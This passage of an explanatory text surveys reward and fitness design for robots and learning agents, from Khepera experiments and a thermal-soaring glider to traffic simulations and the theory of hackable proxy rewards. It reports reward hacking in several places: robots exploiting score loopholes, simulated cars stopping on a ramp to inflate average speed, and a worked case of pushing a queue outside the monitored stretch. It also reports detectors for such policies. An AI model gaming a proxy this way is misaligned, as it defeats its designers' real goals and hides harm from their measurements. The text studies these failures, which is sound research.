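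Here the robot has a reason to visit the charger, because an empty battery ends all further reward. On the small grid, reaching the target ended the reward, so the robot had a reason to wait beside it. The designers still chose the goal, but they put it into the battery rule and the arena instead of the reward formula. They also gave the robot a light to steer by and a battery reading to show when to return.

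Floreano and Mondada tested the best robot from four places equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black patch, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. When they switched off the light, it ended up circling in the middle of the arena. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano moved the light to another corner and left the charger in place. The robot went to the light and searched there until its battery ran out, because it had learned where the charger was relative to the light's old position.

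When evolution continued under the same score, the robots recovered within about 20 generations. Because everything was measured on board, nobody had to rewrite the score for the new layout or tell the robots where the charger was.

The method worked less well when Floreano and Mondada added obstacles. Robots that evolved with obstacles from the start never learned to reach the charger regularly. The researchers then added obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots still reached it from only a few starting positions. The lifetime rule made recharging valuable, but a robot that just missed the charger gained nothing for coming close.

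### Fitness space

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, proposed a way to compare such scores, which they called fitness space. It has three axes:

- Functional to behavioural: a functional score measures how the controller works, such as the rhythm of the signals it sends to a robot's legs. A behavioural score measures the effects, such as the distance walked.
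- Explicit to implicit: an explicit score contains many conditions chosen by the designer, and an implicit one contains few. Dropping the factor for straight driving made the Khepera's score more implicit.
- External to internal: the robot can measure an internal variable itself, such as its battery level. An external variable, such as its exact distance from an obstacle, needs outside equipment or an observer.

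Floreano and Urzelai advise against scoring robots with external variables when evolution will begin in simulation and continue on a physical robot, because those variables may be unavailable outside the simulator.

They also argue that external scores are no more likely to produce the desired result. An outside observer may demand behaviour that the robot's sensors or controller can't support, and using internal variables keeps the designer from relying too much on the observer's viewpoint. However, one of their examples shows the risk of leaving out the outcome. They imagine a legged robot that earns a score for running its motors and keeping its belly off the floor. This score needs no outside equipment, but the robot may "dance" without moving forward much. Measuring the distance covered would show this, but distance is an external variable in their scheme.

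An internal score can specify a goal that the robot can recognise. In Floreano and Urzelai's main experiment, a Khepera robot had to cross a black area to switch on a lamp and then stay on a grey area beneath it. The score was the fraction of time the robot spent on the grey area with the lamp on. A floor sensor on the robot supplied the information for the score, but the controller didn't receive its reading. When Floreano and Urzelai transferred the controllers to a larger robot, the Koala, the task was essentially the same, but they used an external laser system to track the robot's position, switch the lamp and compute the score.

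### How much of the solution the score contains

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, classified scores by how much the designer must already know about solving the task:

| Class | What the score depends on | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching recorded examples of correct actions | Very high |
| Behavioural | How the robot acts | High |
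| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Both how the robot acts and how much of the task it completes | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Performance in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Performance against other robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

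Nelson and colleagues put both Khepera scores in the behavioural class because the formulas measure driving and sensor readings, not whether the robot has completed its task. "Behavioural" means something different in fitness space, where a behavioural score could be the distance a robot has walked. Nelson and colleagues would call that score aggregate if covering distance were the whole task.

They consider aggregate scores necessary for evolving complex behaviour that the designer hasn't already worked out. But like the arrival reward on the grid, these scores give no guidance until some controller completes the task. Detecting success may also require the outside equipment that an internal score avoids.

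Classifying only the formula also misses some of the designer's knowledge. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers introduce knowledge through sensors, training environments and starting conditions, although they consider the fitness function the most explicit source. In the charger experiment, much of the designer's knowledge was in the arena and the battery rule.

*The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) compared four of these classes in simulation, on tasks that included obstacle avoidance and repeated homing, and found that building in more prior knowledge can simplify a task for evolution.

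A score based on the robot's own sensors can also build in a wrong assumption. Besides the score for fast, straight motion, Wales and colleagues tried one that also rewarded equal proximity readings on both sides, assuming that a good robot stays in the middle of the corridor. The evolved robots exploited so many loopholes that the team had to keep revising the formula, and the resulting robots rarely completed a labyrinth.

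The third score was the percentage of the labyrinth the robot had covered, which is close to what Floreano and Mondada had originally wanted. The simulator computed it by marking grid squares as visited. The squares were half as wide as the robot, so some robots weaved from side to side to touch more of them. Others stayed close to the walls and got stuck in corners. Robots trained with this score succeeded consistently only in the simplest labyrinth. Each combination of score and training labyrinth had only four runs, and further tests suggested that longer training with more robots and a more complex labyrinth would help. Still, an external score did not by itself produce better explorers.

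Another option is to score speed, straightness and clearance separately. Multiplying them into one number fixes their relative importance before anyone has seen the results. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) instead evolved a range of controllers with different trade-offs, so the designer could choose one afterwards. In a looping maze based on the early Khepera work, this produced more varied behaviour and was more likely to find the desired behaviour.

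They also describe a study by Moshaiov and Ashram that added a reward for passing set waypoints, to encourage laps. This adds the missing goal to the score, but as with the two-legged maze robot, each new maze needs its own waypoints and a way to detect when the robot reaches them. The original Khepera score needs neither, so a robot could use it in an unfamiliar building, but it would score just as well by driving in circles in the first large room.

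## A glider rewarded from its own instruments

Unlike the Khepera, a glider without an engine can be right to go in circles, but only inside a thermal, a column of warm, rising air. The glider always sinks relative to the air around it, so it gains height only where the air rises faster than the glider sinks. Thermals are invisible, and they form, drift and break up within minutes. In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field* (2018), Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues trained a glider with a two-metre wingspan to climb in thermals using only onboard instruments.

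The task was to gain as much height as possible over several minutes. GPS and a barometer measure height, so this glider, unlike the robot at the wall, could have scored its own success directly, but only at the end. In *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) had rewarded simulated gliders only at the end of a trial, and the reward did not reinforce the early decisions that led to it, so this glider needed a reward at every step.

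### Two cues that point towards stronger lift

The 2016 simulations compared four local readings: the vertical wind velocity, its rate of change, the difference in vertical wind between the two wings, and the temperature. The combination of the rate of change and the difference between the wings worked best. Velocity shows how strong the lift is but not where the centre of the thermal is. If the velocity is increasing, the glider is heading into stronger lift, and if the air is rising faster under one wing, the stronger lift is on that side. The real glider therefore used the vertical wind acceleration, a_z, and the roll-wise torque, ω, the twist that uneven lift gives the wings.

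No instrument on the glider measures either cue directly. To estimate the vertical wind, the flight controller subtracts the glider's vertical speed through the air from its vertical speed relative to the ground. The vertical speed through the air changes whenever the nose bobs up and down or the wings meet the air at a different angle in a turn, and without a correction these changes would appear as gusts in the estimate. Reddy and colleagues modelled both effects from the measured pitch and bank angles. The result is the wind velocity plus an unknown constant, which disappears when the controller computes the rate of change.

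Comparing the wind at the two wingtips would mean subtracting two noisy measurements taken close together. The researchers used the glider's rolling motion instead. When air rises faster under the left wing, the glider rolls to the right. The controller has commanded a certain bank angle and can predict how fast the glider should be rolling towards it, so

ω = measured roll rate − roll rate due to the controller − roll rate due to aerodynamic effects

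The last term covers four effects that the researchers measured in flight, such as the tendency of a tight turn to steepen on its own. They estimate that a typical thermal produces a signal about seven times as strong as the turbulent noise for a_z and about four times as strong for ω. In theory, doubling the glider's wingspan would improve the signal-to-noise ratio for ω by only 12%, because larger eddies would then also twist the wings.

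### 45 states and 15 days of flying

The controller sorted each cue into high, neutral or low, with cut-offs at 0.8 standard deviations of that day's readings. The two cues, with three levels each, and five bank angles, from 30° left to 30° right, give 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 states. The state does not include the glider's position, its height or the wind velocity. Every three seconds during training, the glider increased its bank angle by 15°, decreased it by 15° or kept it the same.

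Reddy and colleagues collected data over 15 days. On 12 of them the glider chose its actions at random, and on the other three it favoured actions that had done well so far. They pooled the records into a table of how often each action led from one state to another and what reward followed, then calculated the best action for every state. They also treated left and right turns as mirror images, so each record counted for two states.

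The resulting policy banks towards the wing with more lift. When the glider senses no difference in lift between its wings, the policy mostly flattens the turn as lift strengthens and tightens it as lift weakens, much like a rule of thumb that the glider pilot Helmut Reichmann published. The policy does not change in flight and keeps no map of the thermal.

### Paying for the change in lift

The reward for each action was a_z at the next step, so it was positive when the lift increased and negative when the lift weakened. The glider got no reward for staying in strong, steady lift, although that is how a glider gains height.

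The reward can still favour the right policies. Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be the vertical wind velocities at successive steps, and let W be their discounted sum:

W = w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …

If each action earns the change in velocity that follows it, the return is

(w₁ − w₀) + γ(w₂ − w₁) + γ²(w₃ − w₂) + …

= (w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …) − (w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₂ + …)

= (W − w₀)/γ − W

= W(1 − γ)/γ − w₀/γ

The glider meets w₀ before its first action, so the last term is the same for every policy. The factor (1 − γ)/γ is positive for γ between 0 and 1, so a policy with a higher W also has a higher return from changes. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way. Dividing each change by three seconds to get an acceleration only rescales the rewards.

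Reddy and colleagues used a γ of 0.8, which makes the factor 0.25. Suppose one glider starts in still air, reaches lift of 2 m/s after one step and stays there. Its W is 8, and it earns 2 from changes in lift. A second glider reaches the lift three steps later, so its W is about 4.1 and it earns about 1.02. A third flies in and out of the lift at alternate steps and earns 1.11. Each exit subtracts the 2 that the entry added, whereas on the small grid, going in and out of the gap earned far more than passing through once.

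This reward resembles potential-based shaping with the wind velocity as the potential. That shaping reward would be γwₜ₊₁ − wₜ, and its total would be the same for every policy. The plain change in velocity, wₜ₊₁ − wₜ, is larger by (1 − γ)wₜ₊₁ at each step, and this small difference is the only incentive to find lift.

The surplus shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.99, the factor is about 0.01, and the glider that arrives early earns 2.00 while the one that arrives late earns 1.94. With γ at exactly 1, the intermediate velocities cancel and the total reward is the final velocity minus the first, so a glider that climbed for three minutes and then drifted into still air would earn the same as one that never found a thermal.

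Reddy and colleagues state more generally that a reward and its time derivatives of any order lead to the same best policy. Repeating the derivation for changes in the changes agrees with this, since the return shrinks by a further factor of 1 − γ each time, as long as the first subtraction uses a value from before the first action. The group's 2016 simulations are also consistent with it. The best reward in them was the wind velocity plus a constant times the acceleration, and a wide range of constants worked about equally well, as expected if both parts favour the same policies.

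The same equivalence appears in a theory of animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a drop in the distance between an animal's internal state, such as its temperature, and the ideal one. They prove that with γ below 1, maximising these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of the distances. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the starting and final states, so an animal could stray dangerously far from the ideal without losing any reward, provided it came back. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

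### Why rewarding the velocity failed

When Reddy and colleagues used the wind velocity as the reward, the glider failed to learn, although this simpler reward should be enough if both rewards rank policies alike. They suggest that the cause may be how long each quantity stays correlated with its own past. This time is minutes for velocity, where the largest eddies in the atmosphere determine it, and a fraction of a second for acceleration, where the smallest eddies do. The time for acceleration is therefore much shorter than the three seconds between actions.

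Suppose a glider in lift of 2 m/s makes a bad turn and ends up in lift of 1.8 m/s. Another glider, in air sinking at 1 m/s, makes a good turn and ends up in air sinking at 0.8 m/s. A reward equal to vertical velocity gives the bad turn 1.8 and the good turn −0.8, because most of each reward reflects where the glider already was. Rewarding the change in vertical velocity gives the bad turn −0.2 and the good turn +0.2.

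The table of 45 states can't correct for this because its states don't include the current velocity. The learning method assumes that the state and action are enough to predict the next reward, but with a velocity reward they are far from enough. More data would average out the difference between good and bad starting places, but a few minutes in one thermal provide little more than a single sample of its strength. The derivation compares exact returns, so it doesn't show how many flights a learner needs to estimate them.

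### The test flights

To test the policy, Reddy and colleagues sent the glider to a fixed spot 250 metres above the ground and measured its average climb rate over three minutes. Over five days they flew 49 trials with the learned policy and 37 with random actions. The median climb rate was 0.35 m/s higher with the learned policy, which adds up to about 63 metres over a trial. A difference this consistent would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. On one longer flight, the glider stayed up for about 12 minutes and spiralled to the height of the low clouds.

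The researchers left out trials with little vertical wind, which they judged by how much the wind velocity varied during the flight. That variation depends partly on where the glider flew, so the policy may have influenced which trials counted. The comparison with random actions also does not show whether the glider climbs better than one that follows Reichmann's rules.

The trials measured height gained, but the reward covers only the motion of the air. The glider's height also depends on how fast it sinks through that air, and a banked glider sinks faster. Under the flight equations in the 2016 paper, with the wings held at a constant angle to the airflow, the sink rate grows roughly as 1/(cos μ)^1.5, where μ is the bank angle. The real glider sank at 0.9 m/s with its wings level, so at 30° it would sink at about 1.12 m/s. The extra 0.22 m/s is large compared with an improvement of 0.35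 m/s, and the reward omits it. A tight turn near the centre of a thermal can still provide enough extra lift to make up for the faster sink, and the trials show that the policy gained height overall. But when two turns have equal lift, the reward does not favour the shallower one.

The discount also limits how far ahead the glider plans. With γ at 0.8 and three-second steps, lift nine seconds away counts about half as much as immediate lift. In the 2016 simulations, gliders climbed best when they planned about 100 seconds ahead. Planning that far ahead with three-second steps would require a γ of about 0.97, which would reduce the factor in the derivation from 0.25 to 0.03.

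### Soaring towards a destination

Reddy and colleagues studied only how a glider can climb in a single thermal, not how it should travel from one to the next. *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar travel task in simulation. Success is the number of randomly placed waypoints the glider reaches in a limited time, and the training reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The trained glider sometimes leaves the direct route to the next waypoint to explore nearby thermals and avoid strongly sinking air. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025) describes another simulated glider, which had to stay in a thermal in horizontal wind. The researchers trained it with reward shaping and gradually introduced more complex wind.

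A destination changes what a local reward can achieve, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, found when they compared rewards for a simulated glider modelled on an albatross. Albatrosses gain energy by repeatedly crossing between slow wind near the sea and faster wind above it. The simulated glider received the local wind, its own airspeed and height, and the position of a target too far away to reach by gliding alone. Every version of the reward included 20 for arriving, −20 for crashing and −15 for running out of time, as well as a penalty for turning or pulling up too hard. The versions differed in what they paid along the way:

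| Reward at each step | Success in tests |
|---|---|
| Energy taken from the wind, plus speed towards the target | 97.3% |
| Speed towards the target only | 94.5% |
| Energy taken from the wind only | 62.4% |
| Change in total energy, plus change in distance to the target | 91.8% |

The energy term depends only on the glider's airspeed, pitch and heading, and on how sharply the wind changes with height, all of which are local quantities. It did worst when used alone, because a glider can collect energy without getting closer to the target. Rewarding speed towards the target did nearly as well alone as with the energy term. Chen and colleagues explain that the crash penalty already forces the glider to take enough energy from the wind to stay up. In training, the glider first learned to avoid crashing and only later to travel efficiently.

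Like the thermal glider's reward, the energy term counts the energy the air supplies but not the energy the aircraft loses, in this case to drag. The last reward in the table includes those losses but did worse than the first, mainly in weak wind or where the wind changed gradually with height. It also measures progress differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the results worse.

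The choice of sensors also affected the results. The same wind speed can occur at different positions within the layer where the wind changes, so wind speed alone may not identify the glider's position, a problem called aliasing. When Chen and colleagues withheld the rate at which the wind changed with height, success in tests fell from 97.3% to 92.3%.

### Following a smell in turbulent air

An agent looking for the source of a smell gets even less information from its sensor. Turbulence breaks the odour into thin, scattered strands, so the agent gets occasional whiffs with no steady increase to follow. In *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents that remember only the time since the last whiff and a running estimate of the wind direction. At each step the agent moves upwind, downwind or to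 either side, relative to that estimate.

Neither cue enters the reward. Each step before the source earns γ − 1, a small penalty, and reaching the source earns 1. If the agent arrives at step T, the penalties add up to γᵀ − 1 and the discounted bonus is γᵀ, so its return is

2γᵀ − 1

The return therefore depends only on whether and when the agent arrives. A real robot could more easily compute a reward for each whiff, but it could collect that reward by staying in a dense part of the plume. The arrival reward requires a way to recognise the source, which the simulation provides here.

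This sparse reward was enough because the agent had little to learn. Its table had one row for each possible time since the last whiff, and it took only a few thousand simulated searches to fill. In a mild wind, the trained agents found the source in about 90% of searches. A standard strategy modelled on insects, in which the agent heads upwind after a whiff and sweeps from side to side when it loses the smell, succeeded in 50% to 70%. When the insect-like strategy succeeded, it was about as fast, so the trained agents' main advantage was finding the plume again after losing it.

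The wind's correlation time matters here too, although it affects the cue and not the reward. A wind estimate with a short memory follows every eddy, while one with a long memory settles on the average wind but responds late to real changes. In a mild steady wind, agents trained with either kind of estimate did about equally well, because each group learned a search pattern suited to its estimate. They did worse when Piro and colleagues switched them to an estimate with a very different memory. In turbulence with no average wind, agents did best with a memory of intermediate length.

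## Cars that see only their neighbours and are scored on the flow of traffic

A car that joins a busy highway can delay drivers it never senses, because the car behind it brakes and the braking spreads backwards. A designer therefore needs measurements from the whole road to judge whether the car drove well. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained simulated cars on scores that imperfectly measured traffic, then evaluated the resulting traffic with a better measure.

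The simulator mixes a few controlled cars with many that follow a standard model of human driving. One road is a highway with a merging on-ramp, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The policy sets each controlled car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars directly ahead and behind.

The true reward favours short commutes for everyone and smooth driving. The controlled cars can't compute it from what they sense, but the simulator can, because it tracks every car. Pan and colleagues used this reward only for testing and trained the policy on proxy rewards of the kind a designer might use when the real goal is hard to measure.

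### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong place

Pan and colleagues sort the mismatches between a proxy and the true reward into three kinds:

- Weighting: the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising acceleration too little.
- Ontology: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
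- Scope: the proxy covers only part of the space or time that matters. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Scope errors come easily with local instruments, since a detector beside a merge measures only the cars that pass it. The traffic experiments covered all three kinds:

| Proxy | Kind of mismatch | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
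|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontology | Yes | Yes |
| Speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Five more proxies came from simulations of epidemic restrictions, insulin treatment and the video game *Riverraid*. Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward. For four of those five, three traffic proxies and one epidemic proxy, the true reward dropped suddenly as the researchers made the policy's network larger. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

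Other ways of making the agent more capable also lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy set accelerations more finely had this effect, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In *Riverraid*, longer training had this effect with one proxy that Pan and colleagues count among the four harmless ones.

### The car that stops on the ramp

When the proxy was average speed, small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars on the highway. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to make room for them. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, because people were stuck on the ramp.

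Suppose there are 21 cars and one of them is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 m/s, and the average is 20. If it stops, the other 20 can drive at 25 m/s, and the average is

(20 × 25 + 0) / 21 ≈ 23.8

In this example, stopping raises the average as soon as the other cars gain more than 1 m/s.

Now suppose each car has 1 km left to drive. If the ramp car merges, every trip takes 50 seconds and the total is 1,050 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 trips take 40 seconds each, or 800 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has waited more than 250 seconds, the total is worse than if it had merged, and it keeps growing while the car waits. Average speed doesn't reflect this delay, because a stopped car counts as zero however long it has waited.

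A poor correlation between average speed and the true reward may help explain the stopped car, but poor correlation doesn't explain the other failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was usually positive, and often strong, even where the true reward fell, though it was lower in the second measurement. Among the cases they tested, only average speed on the merging road had a negative correlation.

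### Speed measured only near the merge

The scope proxy also led to a sudden fall in true reward as the networks grew, but Pan and colleagues describe the stopped car only for the average-speed proxy. Their description is therefore not evidence of what the cars did under the scope proxy.

It is easy to construct a way for this proxy to fail. Suppose 6 of the 21 cars are on the monitored stretch at any time and the other 15 are on the approach. If everyone drives at 20 m/s, the monitored average is 20. If a controlled car holds back the approaching traffic to 8 m/s, the cars ahead might have room to cross the monitored stretch at 25. The monitored average rises to 25, while the average over all 21 cars falls to

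(6 × 25 + 15 × 8) / 21 ≈ 12.9

Every speed reading is accurate, and the controlled car has not touched the detector. The queue simply forms where nobody measures it.

A designer who can't measure the true reward might still notice that a policy drives strangely. Pan and colleagues tested detectors for such policies. Each detector compares the unknown policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward. It runs the unknown policy and checks every ten steps how much the two policies differ in the action they would choose in that situation.

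One of the researchers labelled nine of the 16 policies for the scope proxy problematic and the other seven acceptable, which gives 63 pairs with one policy of each type. Two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored the problematic policy higher in 47 pairs (74.6%). A third, which used the range of the differences, did so in 36 (57.1%), not much better than guessing.

A detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The best results reported for the two averaging detectors correspond to flagging all nine problematic policies and four of the seven acceptable ones. The best result for the range detector is no better than flagging every policy.

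The order reversed for the average-speed proxy. The range detector ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly, while the averaging detectors ranked only 52.7% and 55.4% correctly. A designer would therefore need to know which mistake the proxy contains to pick the right detector.

### Rewards that never disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Average speed and commute time are hackable because they rank stopping and merging in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

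Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A list with a higher proxy score has at least one more of the rooms the proxy rewards, so its true reward is no lower even if it leaves out the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less.

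Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 80% of the time. The first policy has the higher expected proxy score (0.9 versus 0.8) but the lower expected true score (0.9 versus 1.8).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when the policies can be random, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for policies that toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. We can then rescale each reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

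A third policy might score 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin and follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails scores 0.5 on both. The third policy is better than this mixture by the proxy and worse by the true reward, so the rewards are hackable. The same argument works whenever a policy's two scores differ, using a coin weighted to give the mixture a score between them. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if every policy scores the same on both, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

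Skalse and colleagues extended the result to policies that can choose actions at random and depend only on the current state. It still holds if the agent considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it doesn't change how policies are ranked, but a proxy that leaves out part of the road generally won't pass.

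A more encouraging companion theorem states that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does or giving them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, and these lists, treated as points in space, must not all lie on one straight line.

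With just two policies, they always do, and the theorem then fails. A proxy can rank the two policies as the true reward does or give them the same return. Otherwise it reverses their order and is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the omission a minor oversight that doesn't affect the wider conclusions.

The 2026 paper also proves a similar result for simulators. If a simulator's rules of motion differ from the real ones and enough policies are available, the simulator almost always ranks at least two of them in the wrong order. The tracked robot at the doorway had this kind of problem when its tracks spun on a floor that the simulator had modelled poorly.

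These theorems prove only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never produce those policies, and the drop in true reward may be tiny if it does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the experiments, the first traffic proxy, which penalised acceleration too little, caused no drop in true reward.

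### Staying close to ordinary driving

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how designers choose a proxy. A traffic engineer might pick average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r in the situations that arise under a base policy, which here is a model of human driving. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

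Average speed met their condition, although Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for it on the merging road. Both results can hold because correlation depends on the behaviour being measured, which was human-like driving in the first case and policies in training in the second. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so such cases barely affect the correlation under normal driving, but an agent that maximises average speed learns to produce them.

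The remedy is to penalise the policy for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Let Δ be a policy's improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

Δ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [Δ(proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here χ² measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour is compared with the base policy's. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1, so it is 0 when the two policies behave identically.

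Suppose r is 0.8, and a car spends 10% of its time stopped on the ramp, while human drivers spend 0.1%. If the rest of its driving is normal, χ² is about 9.8 and the square-root term is about 1.9, so the proxy would have to improve by more than about 1.9 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true improvement. If the car spent only 0.2% of its time stopped, χ² would be about 0.001, and the proxy would have to improve by more than about 0.02 standard deviations.

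In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate how unusual each situation is, and subtract a penalty based on its estimate from the reward. Here are their traffic results, where the true reward is negative because it counts commute time:

| How they obtained the policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 |
| Model of human driving (base policy) | −2,280 |
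| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

The penalty prevented the collapse and achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. But the 84% is for the best of several penalty strengths, judged by true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not measure. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on r, and estimating r requires measuring the true reward on at least a sample of normal driving.

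The penalty also discourages good behaviour that human drivers never show. The guarantee would not cover a manoeuvre that no human driver uses, even if it were the best way to smooth traffic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the proxy. The paper proves that the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

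### One score for several robots

Even a correct score for the whole road can be hard to learn from when several agents share it. If four controlled cars are driving and average speed rises, each car receives the same reward, whether it helped, did nothing or got in the way. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In 1999, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without agent i:

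Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Suppose three robots are waiting at a gap. If one or two try to pass at once, they get through, and the team scores 1 for each. If all three try, the gap jams, nobody gets through, and the team scores 0. Taking a robot out of the calculation has the same effect as having it wait.

| Other robots that try | Team score if this robot waits | Team score if it tries | Difference reward for trying |
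|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

When all three robots try to get through, each receives 0 − 2 = −2, because the other two would have got through without it. The difference reward measures the effect of each robot's own choice with the other choices held fixed, so the three rewards add up to −6 even though the team has lost only 2.

A purely local reward, such as 1 to each robot that gets through, would not teach the third robot to wait, because it would get 0 whether it waited or joined the jam. The shared team score gives it a reason to wait, since the team gets 2 if it waits and 0 if it joins. The difference reward preserves this gap of 2 because it subtracts a number that the robot's choice doesn't affect. Colby and Tumer, in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, proved that difference rewards change neither the ranking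 of an agent's actions nor the combinations of actions from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

The difference reward contains less noise from other agents than the shared score does. Suppose there are ten such gaps with three robots at each, and every robot tries half the time. Trying raises the team score by 0.25 on average, but events at the other nine gaps shift that score by about 2.3 in a typical round. The difference reward removes the effect of those nine gaps. With the shared score, a robot would need about seven times as many rounds to measure the benefit of trying with the same accuracy. With a hundred gaps, it would need about 72 times as many. With only one gap, it would need slightly fewer rounds than with the difference reward.

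A difference reward correctly measures a car's effect on the team score, but it doesn't help if that score represents the wrong goal, as the average speed of the 21 cars does. Without the ramp car, the others would average 25 m/s, so the ramp car receives 20 − 25 = −5 for merging and 23.8 − 25 = −1.2 for stopping. Stopping is still better by 3.8, the same margin as under the shared average.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that difference rewards leave the average policy update unchanged. Their proof assumes that everything they subtract is independent of the agent's action. This is true within a step, but in tasks with many steps, the terms subtracted at later steps depend on states that the action may have influenced.

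For example, a robot might choose between two corridors. In the left one, the team scores 10 whatever the robot does next. In the right one, the team scores 1 if the robot acts and 0 if it waits. The robot's difference reward, measured against waiting, is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the robot would learn to go right. Avoiding this would require calculating the consequences of each choice to the end of the episode.

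### What it takes to compute the difference

Calculating the difference reward requires the score for a situation that didn't happen. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) point out in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that to work out this score, an agent would need to know the state of the whole system, every other agent's action and the rule that turns them into a score. A car that senses only two neighbours doesn't have any of this information.

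The structure of the score sometimes reduces what an agent has to know. When each agent chooses one of several crowded resources, it affects only the one it picks. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the terms for the other resources then cancel. A robot at one of the ten gaps needs to know only how many robots tried that gap. The driver of a merging car would need to know more, because the braking the car causes can spread far up the road.

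A simulator can compute the difference directly by running the same moment twice. Moghaddasi (2026) did this in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* for eight simulated agents that fight a fire on a 64 by 64 grid. Each agent sees a 21 by 21 window around itself and a coarse summary of the fire, but not its teammates' positions. After each step, the simulator repeats it without one agent's firefighting, using the same random numbers for the spread of the fire. The extra burning in the repeat becomes that agent's reward.

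Agents trained with the replayed reward ended with a burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents that shared one reward. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map. The replayed reward did better than the shared reward in all eight pairs of training runs, and better than a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire in all eight. An agent could in principle earn more by letting a fire grow, because there would be more burning to prevent, but the lower burn scores suggest that this did not cancel the reward's benefit.

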